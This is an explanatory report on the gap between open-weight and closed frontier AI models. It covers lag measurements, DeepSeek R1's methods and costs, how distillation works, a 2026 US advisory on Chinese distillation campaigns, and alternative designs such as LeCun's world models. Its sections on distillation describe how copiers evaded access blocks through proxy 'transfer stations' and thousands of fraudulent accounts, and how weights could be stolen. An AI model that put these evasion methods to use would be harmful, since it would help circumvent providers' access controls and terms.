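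*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag from the first day a public closed model reached its score. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on an Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days before 3 December 2026, and by December Fable 5.2 had reached 368. The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, but it grew by a day each day because Kimi's score stayed the same. A lag measured just after a follower's release will therefore look shorter than one measured just before.

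Open-weight models have trailed the frontier by varying amounts at release, with no obvious trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in July 2024, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. In 2024 Meta was closer to the frontier than most open-weight developers have been since, but it has lost ground while spending more.

Amazon is another rich company that trails. In December 2026 its Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind the closed frontier, 84 days further behind than Moonshot's Kimi. Amazon is one of the world's largest investors in AI infrastructure, while Moonshot competes with Anthropic and OpenAI with "far, far fewer resources", according to the newsletter Interconnects.

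Its author, Nathan Lambert, has said he was surprised that the closed labs' greater compute did not widen their lead from the second half of 2025, according to a summary by 4o4-ai. He also thinks that closed models tend to be more reliable and useful than open models with similar scores. The gap is small partly because followers learn from the leaders' models and methods.

The gap looks larger in some fields than in others. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index that covers only cybersecurity. In October 2026 the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese lab Z.ai, scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (released in March) and GPT-5.5 (released in April). The best closed model by then scored 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

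In July, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models trailed closed frontier models in cybersecurity by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* (2026) reports that the gap differed between two kinds of test. On 70 separate tasks, Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from four months before. In simulated company networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack step by step, the gap was about seven months. The institute considered the network result weaker evidence because it had fewer scenarios of that kind.

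Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, compared the length of the tasks that models can complete and estimated a gap of 4.4 months in September, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its estimate is close to Epoch AI's general figure of four months.

How far the United States appears to lead China depends heavily on the unit. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* put the best American model 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026. On Arena, where top models score around 1,500, that is a lead of about 40 points, which means winning about 56 percent of comparisons. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, points out that evaluations have consistently found Chinese models months behind. Both findings can be true, because people comparing two good answers may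 only slightly prefer the one from the more advanced model.

### Whether labs improve most where they lag

Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, asked whether competition makes labs more alike in overall performance, in their particular strengths, or both. They began with a mathematical model in which each lab divides its investment among capabilities, such as coding and maths, to win as many comparisons with its rivals as it can.

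In this model, labs catch up when further investment in a capability brings diminishing returns and a lab that trails in a capability improves by at least a fixed share of its gap. If a lab closed 48 percent of its gap with every release and the leader stood still, a 100-point gap would shrink to 52, then 27, then 14. The lab would keep getting closer without ever passing the leader, so this mechanism explains why labs cluster at the top better than it explains why the lead changes.

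The labs can keep different specialties if, for example, one is better at turning investment into coding ability and another at turning it into writing ability.

Raman and colleagues then looked for these patterns in Arena ratings from March 2024 to September 2026. The data covered 422 models from 59 organisations, and the analysis used eight categories that Arena had tracked throughout, including coding, maths and creative writing. For 12 developers with enough major releases, they compared each new flagship model with the one it replaced. They fitted this relationship:

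Improvement in a category = β × gap to the best rival + the developer's usual improvement in that category + the category's general improvement in that quarter

The last two terms remove progress that would have happened anyway. β measures the link between the size of a gap and the improvement that follows. The estimate was 0.48, so a gap 10 points larger than usual went with 4.8 points of extra improvement. β was positive for 10 of the 12 developers.

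Rating errors could produce such a result by chance. If an unlucky set of votes makes an old model's maths rating too low, both its gap and its successor's improvement look too large. Correcting for this lowered the estimate only from 0.487 to 0.480. The researchers also split 116,257 votes at random into halves and rated the same models separately on each half. Luck alone produced a coefficient of about 0.10, much smaller than the one they had found.

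They also compared categories within the same release, which removes the effect of some releases being better than others. The coefficient rose to 0.95, meaning a new model improved almost 10 points more in a category where its predecessor had been 10 points further behind. This is good evidence that labs work on their weaknesses, or at least that weaknesses are easier to fix than strengths are to extend. It does not show that weaker labs improve faster than stronger ones overall.

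The leader's advantage in overall performance shrank between July 2024 and September 2026, by 53 percent over the 10th-ranked model and by 66 percent over the 50th-ranked model. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader grew by a factor of 2.4, so the gap narrowed between labs as well as between models. Customers also spread their use across more developers. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, the effective number of developers that customers used, which counts large shares more heavily than small ones, grew by a factor of 2.7 from January 2025 to August 2026.

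Some developers had lasting strengths or weaknesses in particular categories. In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the developer did better than its overall strength would suggest in every quarter, or worse in every quarter. For example, Anthropic's models did relatively badly in the general English category, while those of the Canadian company Cohere did relatively well in creative writing.

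Raman and colleagues do not claim that rankings cause labs to converge. Another difficulty is that Arena measures what people prefer. If a judge finds two answers good enough, the ratings will be close even when one model could solve much harder problems. Some of the crowding may therefore come from the judges' limits. Closed frontier models have kept a lead of months on harder tests over the same period, which fits this explanation.

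### Saturated benchmarks and unreleased models

Benchmarks have a similar limit. They hide the leader's advantage when models approach the highest possible score, which researchers call saturation, or when the test is too hard for every model. Mantell and Stewart describe an example of saturation from Slay the Spire, a strategy video game. The best models win more than 90 percent of their games at the basic difficulty, which makes them look nearly equal. At the hardest difficulty, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol wins 20 percent and GPT-6 Astra 17 percent, while the other models tested win almost none.

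Testers respond by replacing old benchmarks, which makes scores from different dates hard to compare. GPT-5.5 scored 60 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index in April 2026. The newer Claude Fable 5.1 scored 53 later that year, after Artificial Analysis changed the tests. Raschka used a different index to avoid this problem.

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divided the history of language models into early scaling, reasoning and agentic eras, and tested models from each era on benchmarks that suited it. With each new era, the time open-weight models took to match the era's first closed model fell by about half. Followers can reach these milestones sooner and still be just as far behind the frontier, because the leading models have improved since the one that opened the era.

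A model's score on a public benchmark can also overstate its ability, because the lab can train it on similar questions or even on the answers. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on nine public benchmarks and eight private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. The same pattern appeared when Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did well on clearly defined tasks, while open-weight models struggled even with those.

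All these comparisons leave out unreleased models. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later, so for most of that time outsiders thought the frontier was much lower than it was. Delays distort the measured gap only if they differ between labs. For example, if a leader waits four months to release a model, a follower waits one, and the follower's release comes three months after the leader's, then the follower finished its model six months after the leader.

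In November 2026, OpenAI gave outsiders an unusual look at its unreleased work by publishing its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted that perplexity improved little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved greatly by GPT-6.2. The next model, which OpenAI had not released, was better again. Perplexity covers only the first stage of training, so it misses the reasoning methods behind much of the progress in those three years. It also depends on the test text and on how each model divides text into units, so other labs would have to agree on a common method before anyone could use it to compare their unreleased models with OpenAI's.

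## 2025 to 2026: how followers copy a leader

Labs with far less compute than the leaders have stayed only months behind them, partly because they can copy. The best-documented case is R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek released in January 2025, four months after OpenAI's first o1 model. DeepSeek published R1's parameters and much of its method, so outsiders know a good deal about what the company invented but still disagree about what it took from others.

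### What R1 matched and what it cost

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared their model with the version of o1 that OpenAI released in December 2024. The table gives some of the results.

| Test | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (school maths competition) | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 (maths problems) | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 49.2% | 48.9% |
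| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Aider Polyglot (editing code) | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 30.1% | 47.0% |

o1 beat R1 on six of the 11 tests with results for both models, according to Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1*. R1 also solved 75 percent of the AIME problems set in 2025, after its training, compared with 80 percent for o1, so memorised answers do not explain the close result. But by then OpenAI had announced results for o3, which was considerably stronger.

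The famous $5.6 million is the cost of training V3, the model from which DeepSeek built R1. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) counts 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips and assumes a rent of $2 an hour. Turning V3 into R1 took another 147,000 hours, or $294,000, which brings the total to about $5.9 million.

Some people suspected DeepSeek of hiding the true figure. Epoch AI checked the reported figure by calculating how much computation a model of V3's size needs for that much training text. The reported chips could have done that computation in the reported time at about 23 percent of their theoretical speed, which is unimpressive but plausible.

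The total covers little besides the final training runs. DeepSeek wrote that the V3 figure excluded earlier research and experiments. In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated that the company's servers had cost about $1.6 billion, and that it shared around 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that founded it. R1 is therefore poor evidence that a lab can reach the frontier for a few million dollars. A lab that already knows what to do might manage the final runs for that much, but the research needed to get to that point costs far more.

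### What DeepSeek invented and what it may have taken

DeepSeek developed several of R1's most important techniques itself. One was a form of attention (the mechanism by which a transformer uses earlier text) that cuts the memory needed for each conversation by about 93 percent. Another was GRPO, a less compute-intensive way to do reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and learns from the rewards they earn.

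DeepSeek had already used GRPO to train a maths model. It now applied the method to an experimental version of R1 called R1-Zero, rewarding correct final answers without showing the model any worked solutions. R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each question, and GRPO compared each answer with the others:

Advantage of an answer = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards

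Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and each right answer earns a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so right answers score +1.7 and wrong ones −0.6. Training then makes the model more likely to write answers like the right ones. The usual method needs a second model, often as large as the first, to estimate how well an answer is going, but GRPO does not. R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training.

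According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had bypassed OpenAI's access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs. Arbel and Tokson write that DeepSeek's V3 model repeatedly identifies itself as ChatGPT and reproduces GPT-4's jokes.

DeepSeek's researchers have a more innocent explanation for such traces. They say they trained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek has not published the training data, so outsiders cannot check this.

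Guo and colleagues also tested whether their method depends on o1's outputs. They applied it to a small maths model that Alibaba released in August 2024, a month before o1 was released. The resulting model solved 22.3 percent of the AIME 2024 problems, against 7.9 percent for Alibaba's own finished version. This is good evidence that the method works without o1's outputs, although it does not show that DeepSeek trained R1 without them.

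### Publication, staff, imitation and theft

Knowledge spreads most openly through publication. OpenAI released its first GPT model a year after Google published the transformer. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, only seven months after DeepSeek described V3, and used nearly the same architecture.

A lab that releases a whole model saves followers even more work. In November 2023 the eight-month-old Chinese startup 01.AI topped a ranking of open models using technology from Meta's Llama, according to The Straits Times' *China's rush to dominate AI comes with a twist*. 01.AI's founder, Lee Kai-Fu, replied that the company had trained the model from scratch on its own data. Rich labs copy poorer ones too. After DeepSeek released R1, Meta reportedly set up "war rooms" to work out how DeepSeek had built it.

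Staff who move between labs carry knowledge that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed. Anthropic's founders included Tom Brown and Jared Kaplan, who had led OpenAI's papers on GPT-3 and scaling laws. Anthropic still took about three years to reach the top of Arena, though it also had to raise money and build a company. Meta was still well behind more than a year after it hired researchers from its competitors in 2025. Sometimes the transfer is illegal. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

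A lab can start imitating a rival as soon as it knows that something is possible, because it can then stop spending on alternatives. OpenAI explained little about o1, but Google released a reasoning model three months later and DeepSeek released R1 a month after that. Patel and colleagues thought R1 had caught up unusually fast because the method was new and the first gains were cheap. They expected followers to take longer as labs spent more on the method. That has not happened so far, at least among open-weight models, since Kimi K3 was closer to the frontier at its release than R1 had been.

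Stealing a model's parameters, or weights, would be the quickest method. R1's 671 billion parameters take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each, which an ordinary one-gigabit connection could copy in an hour and a half. No lab is publicly known to have caught up this way. The closest case is Meta's first Llama model, offered only to approved researchers in February 2023. Someone posted its weights on a public forum about a week later.

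The danger of theft may be growing. Google's security researchers reported in September 2026 that hackers were increasingly targeting AI models and source code, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out 'industrial-scale' theft*. But a thief gets a finished model without the knowledge needed to build the next one. A lab with a different design could not add the stolen weights to its own system, so it would have to run the model unchanged or train its own system on the model's outputs.

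### How distillation works

Distillation needs neither the leader's weights nor its cooperation, only its model's answers. The stronger model is the teacher and the model in training is the student. A typical project has four steps:

1. The follower collects questions, preferably ones with answers it can check.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the replies, including the reasoning if the teacher shows it.
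3. It throws out wrong or badly written replies.
4. It trains the student to predict the remaining replies one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

In the last step, the follower adjusts the student's parameters to reduce this quantity:

Loss = −Σ log P(teacher's next token | the question and the reply so far)

P is the probability the student gives to the token the teacher wrote. The formula does not include the teacher's architecture or parameters, and it does not specify how the student calculates P. Any design that can predict text can therefore learn from a transformer's answers. A fuller version of distillation also uses the probabilities the teacher gave to the tokens it did not choose. These contain more information, but companies usually keep most of them private.

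DeepSeek showed how well the simple version works by training smaller models from Alibaba and Meta on R1's outputs. One with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent on AIME 2024, close to R1's 79.8. The same base model reached only 47.0 percent when DeepSeek trained it with large-scale reinforcement learning instead. Distillation thus closed more than three-quarters of the gap between that score and R1's, and needed much less computing power.

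It also needed little text. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens, compared with 14.8 trillion for V3's initial training. At o1's list price of $60 per million tokens, that much text would have cost a lab about $260,000, although OpenAI would not have shown the lab o1's full reasoning.

A follower can start copying a leader's model as soon as the leader sells access to it. In November 2024, two months after OpenAI released the first version of o1, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described turning about 5,000 of its answers into 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used the examples to improve an Alibaba model with 72 billion parameters. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* reported that Reuters found this and similar cases in more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents.

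### Teaching a model with a different design

DeepSeek's student models differed from R1 in size and some details, but they were all transformers. Other researchers have distilled between much less similar designs.

In *Training Data-Efficient Image Transformers & Distillation through Attention* (2021), Touvron, Cord and colleagues trained a transformer to recognize images with help from a convolutional network, the older design used by AlexNet. The transformer identified 81.8 percent of test images correctly when it trained alone. When it also learned from the convolutional network's single best guess for each image, it reached 83.4 percent, slightly more than that network's 82.9 percent.

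The best-studied alternative to the transformer for language is Mamba, which keeps a running summary of the text so far instead of looking back at every earlier token. In *Transformers to SSMs* (2024), Bick, Li and colleagues distilled a small Microsoft transformer into a Mamba model using 3 billion tokens. The Mamba model averaged 62.6 percent on six standard tests, compared with 64.9 percent for the transformer. A similar Mamba model trained from scratch on about a hundred times as much text averaged 59.6 percent.

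However, this method copied some of the teacher's weights and trained the student to match the teacher's internal calculations. A follower can do that only with an open-weight model.

*M1* (2025), by Wang, Li and colleagues, comes closer to what an outside lab could do. They converted a small Llama model into one that was mostly Mamba, then trained it on written solutions from reasoning models and gave it reinforcement learning. The resulting model did about as well in maths as models of similar size distilled from R1, and wrote answers more than three times as fast. The conversion needed Llama's weights, but the team used only text from the reasoning models.

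A lab with an unusual design can therefore acquire some of a leader's skills without adopting the leader's architecture. These experiments used models hundreds of times smaller than R1, so it is uncertain how much would carry over to frontier models. The design also has to handle text, so a system that learned mainly by controlling a robot, for example, would have less use for a chatbot's answers.

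### What a student misses, and whether it can pass its teacher

A model trained on another model's answers can sound like that model without knowing as much. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. People often rated the imitations about as highly as ChatGPT, but the imitations had learned its confident style better than its facts. On tasks that the copied answers did not cover well, they closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT.

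The models distilled from R1 did much better, partly because they started out stronger and learned from long, checked solutions. Still, a follower learns only what it thinks to ask about, and distillation doesn't give it the leader's training methods, chips or customers. Sytsma warns that a follower can close the gap in capability and still trail in infrastructure and in how widely people use its AI.

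A student can still outperform its teacher. If a teacher solves 60 percent of a set of problems and the follower discards the wrong solutions, the student learns only from correct ones. The student may also start out more capable than its teacher. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2. When they adjusted the training so that GPT-4 could keep its own answers where they differed from the teacher's, it performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks and far better than its teacher.

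A follower with a better design could use distillation to reach roughly the leader's level with little compute, then spend the rest of its compute on going further. But it would need to make that further progress by itself, and the Shanghai researchers warned that labs which rely too much on distillation may stop innovating and have to wait for others' breakthroughs. DeepSeek's researchers likewise concluded that advancing the frontier may still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

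### The September 2026 advisory

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) lists the accusations against each company.

| Company | What the agencies said it did | When |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Ran organised campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok | Since late 2024 |
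| Moonshot AI | Took millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT for its Kimi models | From mid-2025 |
| Alibaba | Distilled Claude and GPT-5 to improve its Qwen models | Late 2025 |
| StepFun | Copied reasoning and coding abilities | Late 2025 to early 2026 |
| Z.ai | Took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus | By mid-2026 |
| MiniMax | Took written reasoning and data for reinforcement learning | No date given |

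Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) reports that the agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy, not merely a supplement. The agencies also objected that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure leaves out the cost of data from distillation. Judging by the $260,000 example, the answers themselves could have been fairly cheap, but DeepSeek would have avoided the much larger cost of developing a model that could write them.

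China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless. Its spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accused the United States of a double standard (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Reuters reported that Chinese officials had already defended distillation as standard practice when they met US officials in Chengdu in July. The Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitments.

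Distillation is legal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, distinguishes legitimate distillation, which makes smaller and cheaper models, from large covert campaigns. The administration accused Moonshot of running such a campaign against Anthropic's Fable, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

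People also disagree about how much distillation has contributed to China's progress. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The technical evidence is consistent with both accounts. A few billion tokens were enough to greatly improve DeepSeek's student models, so the quantities in the advisory could have made a large difference. But R1-Zero learned to reason without worked solutions, and distillation does not explain why V3 took so little compute to train. V3 had an advantage over an older Llama model that used about twice as much compute, and Epoch AI attributes this largely to better architecture. Nobody has publicly tested how far behind these companies would be without outputs from American models.

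Kratsios argued in April that distilled models may not keep up as leaders get better at blocking distillation. If he is right, effective defences should widen the gap between leaders and followers. The gap had not widened by November, when Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, but this is only weak evidence against him, because the defences may not be working yet.

### How leaders respond, and what it costs them

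OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from the start and showed users a summary. Epoch AI thinks R1 makes the reason clear, since fairly brief training on written reasoning can turn an ordinary language model into a competent reasoner. But customers also want to see how a model reached its answer, and R1 let them. OpenAI began giving fuller summaries in February 2025, within weeks of R1's release. Even when a lab hides the reasoning, rivals can still copy the final answers.

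A leader that restricts access loses customers and may send them to its competitors. Tobin's *China fuelling AI goals with state backing, open source, infra funding* describes how developers in China turned to open models, at first mostly Meta's, when OpenAI blocked the country in July 2024. Determined followers can also get around a block. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the US agencies described a grey market of intermediaries, known as transfer stations, that hide where requests come from. Even a small group of users can be hard to police. Security Management reported in April 2026 that Anthropic had limited access to its Mythos model, then had to investigate claims that unauthorised people were using it.

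A leader can instead try to detect the copying. The agencies suggested looking for accounts that run day and night, and for groups of accounts that behave alike. But individual accounts may not stand out. Anthropic said that three Chinese labs had made 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of only about 670 per account. According to Lawfare, Google disclosed a campaign of 100,000 queries to Gemini, and a large business might send that many for ordinary reasons.

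The agencies also advised companies to vary their models' answers, limit the depth of reasoning, or quietly move suspected copiers to a weaker model. Honest customers suspected by mistake would then pay for worse answers without knowing it. Shepard (2026) reports in *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* that the agencies also wanted American labs to share what they learn about these campaigns. Sharing would make groups of accounts easier to find, but it requires competitors to cooperate.

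Delaying release is the surest defence against distillation, because followers cannot distill a model they cannot query. If a follower needs four months to copy a model after release, holding it back for three months gives the leader a seven-month lead, during which it can use the model for its own research. But the leader earns nothing from selling the model during those three months, and its closest rivals may release first. A delay by one lab also does little if others sell models that are nearly as good. The agencies accused DeepSeek of distilling from four American companies, so if one of them had held back its best model, DeepSeek could still have learned from the other three.

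## 2025 to 2026: labs that bet on a different design

To pass the leader, a follower needs something the leader lacks. Several new labs have raised large sums to pursue other designs because their founders think today's language models are the wrong design for AGI. Their chances depend partly on how much design has mattered so far compared with computing power.

### Splitting progress between compute and method

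Mertens and colleagues approached this question statistically. For each of their 809 models they collected the training compute, release date, developer and score on MMLU-Pro, then fitted this relationship:

Log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + effect of the period + effect of the developer + remainder

The log-odds is the natural logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. The period effect represents methods the whole field shares, the developer effect represents whatever one lab does better than others, and the remainder is specific to the individual model. A tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, so a developer effect of 0.79 has the same effect as using ten times the compute.

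Compute explained 32 percent of the variation in scores, differences between developers 14 percent and shared progress about 7 percent. The other 47 percent came from differences between individual models. Among models from the same developer, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of their compute as those at the 10th. A lab that has built one very efficient model therefore may not have a method it can repeat.

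The developer effects, converted into compute, imply that OpenAI is about 10 times as efficient as a typical small developer, Anthropic about 9 times and Google about 6 times. The estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic are very uncertain because both keep their training compute secret. If the estimates are right, the three labs that have led since 2023 differ by less than a factor of two. DeepSeek, which is famous for its efficiency, is only 2.3 times as efficient as a typical small developer by the same measure.

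The results for frontier models are more discouraging for a lab with fewer resources. Mertens and colleagues compared the best model from the start of their period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2 percent, with the best from the end, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6 percent. The table breaks down this improvement. The parts do not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Source of the improvement | Change in log-odds | Effect on the odds |
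|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | 18 times higher |
| Shared methods | +0.7 | Twice as high |
| The developer's own methods | +0.3 | 1.3 times as high |
| The individual model | −1.3 | About a quarter as high |
| Total | +2.5 | About 13 times higher |

Compute alone would have produced a larger improvement than the actual one. The figure is negative because GPT-4.5 used its compute less efficiently than OpenAI's other models. Mertens and colleagues conclude that developers without access to rapidly growing compute are likely to fall behind at the frontier.

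The study leaves out reasoning models, because nobody had comparable figures for the compute they use while answering. Leaving them out makes compute look more important. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate that the switch to reasoning was equivalent to multiplying initial training compute by ten. When Mertens and colleagues added ten reasoning models to their data, frontier progress depended less on compute, though it was still the largest factor.

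A more basic limit is that the study covers only language models, nearly all of them transformers. It measures how much labs gained from variations on one design, so it gives little evidence of what a different design would be worth.

### Why gains that grow with scale favour the richer lab

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compared two designs. It aimed to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made language model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. It started with a small modern transformer, reversed recent improvements one at a time, and measured how much extra compute the model then needed to reach the same accuracy.

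Most of the improvements gave less than a twofold gain. The separate gains, including the one from switching away from the older LSTM architecture, multiply to 21.7, but the researchers measured a combined gain of only 7.9 because the improvements had partly overlapping effects. Most of the 22,000-fold gain therefore had to come from something else.

The best candidate was the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, which grew with compute in the experiments. Extending that trend gave an advantage of about 77 times at 2017 compute levels and 352 times at 2023 levels. A better balance between model size and the amount of training text contributed another factor of 3.7, which also grew with scale. Everything else contributed a factor of 2.6. Multiplying the 2023 advantage by these two factors gives roughly 3,360, which leaves a gap of 6.5 times from the earlier estimate.

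If a design's efficiency gain grows with scale, a lab with more compute benefits more from it. In the earlier example, a rival with 2 units of compute passed a leader with 10 by finding a design six times as efficient. Suppose the gain doubles with every fivefold increase in compute, which is roughly what the small experiments suggest. When the leader copies the design, its gain is 12, so its 10 units do the work of 120 units running the old design. The rival's 2 units still do the work of 12. Copying the rival's design has therefore raised the leader's advantage from five-to-one to ten-to-one.

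*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only if a lab has enough training compute to use them. A lab without that compute could invent a better algorithm and gain nothing from it until it bought more chips.

The poorer lab might also fail to recognise that it had found a better design, since some such designs may look worse than the existing method in small experiments. The transformer was easier to recognise because it was already several times as efficient as the LSTM in the smallest tests.

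The same results provide the best statistical argument for trying new designs. On a logarithmic scale, the switch to the transformer accounts for 72 percent of the progress that the researchers could explain. If progress comes mainly from rare changes in architecture, a good replacement for the transformer may matter more than many small improvements to it.

The measurements are shaky, however. The largest model in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, a quarter as many as OpenAI's first GPT. Epoch AI objects that the extrapolation runs about five orders of magnitude beyond the data. The researchers accept that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap, because few people have worked on scaling them up.

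### Better data can look like a better design

Some of what researchers call algorithmic progress may not come from changes in architecture. Epoch AI points out that if efficiency grew tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier. The two designs are too similar for that to be plausible, and Epoch AI thinks much of the difference comes from better training data.

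In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of seven published training recipes from 2019 to 2025 and seven public collections of text from the same period. Better data was equivalent to using 12.0 times as much compute, and better recipes to using 3.7 times as much. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, so newer text helped old and new recipes alike.

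This makes a design advantage harder to identify from outside. A small lab whose models do surprisingly well may have chosen better training text, which a leader can copy without changing its architecture. But Patel and Han warn against dismissing work on models. They think its main value was to make much larger training runs possible by preventing breakdowns that never occur in small ones, though their own experiments were too small to measure this.

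All seven recipes were for transformers that learn from text. A lab that builds a system to learn from video or from its own actions cannot rely on the same improvements in data, and may have to collect its own data.

### AMI Labs and world models

The best-known lab betting on a different design is Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs. Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer, founded it after leaving his position as Meta's chief AI scientist in November 2025. AMI builds world models, which LeCun defines as models that let an AI agent predict the consequences of its actions, according to AP's *All the world’s a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building ‘physical AI’* (2026).

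LeCun thinks language models lack grounding in physical reality and lasting memory of their experiences. The News' *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* reports that he expects the models to become more useful, particularly for writing code, but never to reach human-level intelligence.

Language models' recent progress makes LeCun's case harder to defend for intellectual work. Benaich notes that models are nearing the maximum scores within months on maths, science and coding tests that were supposed to challenge them for years. LeCun's case is stronger for physical tasks. Martin Hebert, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, told AP that picking up a coffee mug involves geometry, movement and contact, and is much more complex than predicting the next word.

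AMI's starting point is an architecture called JEPA (joint embedding predictive architecture), which LeCun proposed at Meta in 2022. When it learns from video, it works roughly as follows:

1. A network called an encoder turns one part of the video into a list of numbers, known as a representation.
2. The encoder does the same for another part, such as the next second.
3. A second network, the predictor, tries to work out the second representation from the first.
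4. Training adjusts both networks to make the prediction more accurate.

A model that generates video has to predict every pixel, including the movement of each leaf in the wind. JEPA predicts only the representation, so the encoder can leave out details that nobody could predict. But the encoder could also cheat by producing the same numbers for every video. The predictor would then always be right, and the system would have learned nothing. LeJEPA, a version that Randall Balestriero and LeCun published in November 2025, prevents this with a second term:

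Loss = prediction error + λ × departure of the representations from a Gaussian distribution

A Gaussian distribution is a bell curve, here in many dimensions, and λ sets the weight of the second term. If every video produced the same numbers, the representations would have no spread, and the second term would be large.

### What world models have achieved so far

Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026) describes two papers from LeCun's group. In the first, David Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero proved that under certain conditions LeJEPA recovers the real variables underlying its input, such as an object's position and speed. One condition is that these variables follow a Gaussian distribution, the only distribution for which the guarantee holds in the class of worlds they studied.

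They tried this on a simulated robot arm with two joints. When the training images covered the possible joint angles evenly, the model recovered the true angles almost perfectly (R² of about 0.95, where 1 is perfect). When the images came from an arm pursuing a goal, which kept it to a narrow range of positions, R² never exceeded 0.5. This is a problem for a company that wants to sell to industry, because factory robots do goal-directed work. The second paper tested current world models under harder conditions and found them brittle.

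Comparisons with other kinds of model are encouraging but narrow. In December 2025 LeCun and several researchers who later joined AMI published VL-JEPA, a model with 1.6 billion parameters that interprets images. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* reports that VL-JEPA performed about as well at image understanding as the best models with 2 billion parameters, with 2.85 times fewer decoding operations. This saving is useful but small next to the differences in compute between labs.

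LeCun and Balestriero then made a larger claim in a paper of 29 October 2026. They say they have shown that a small model with good training data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size (Cadot, 2026, *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM ne...*). If the result holds up, it supports LeCun's view that text is an inefficient way to learn about physical reality. But a model with a better picture of the world is still a long way from being able to do a wide range of jobs.

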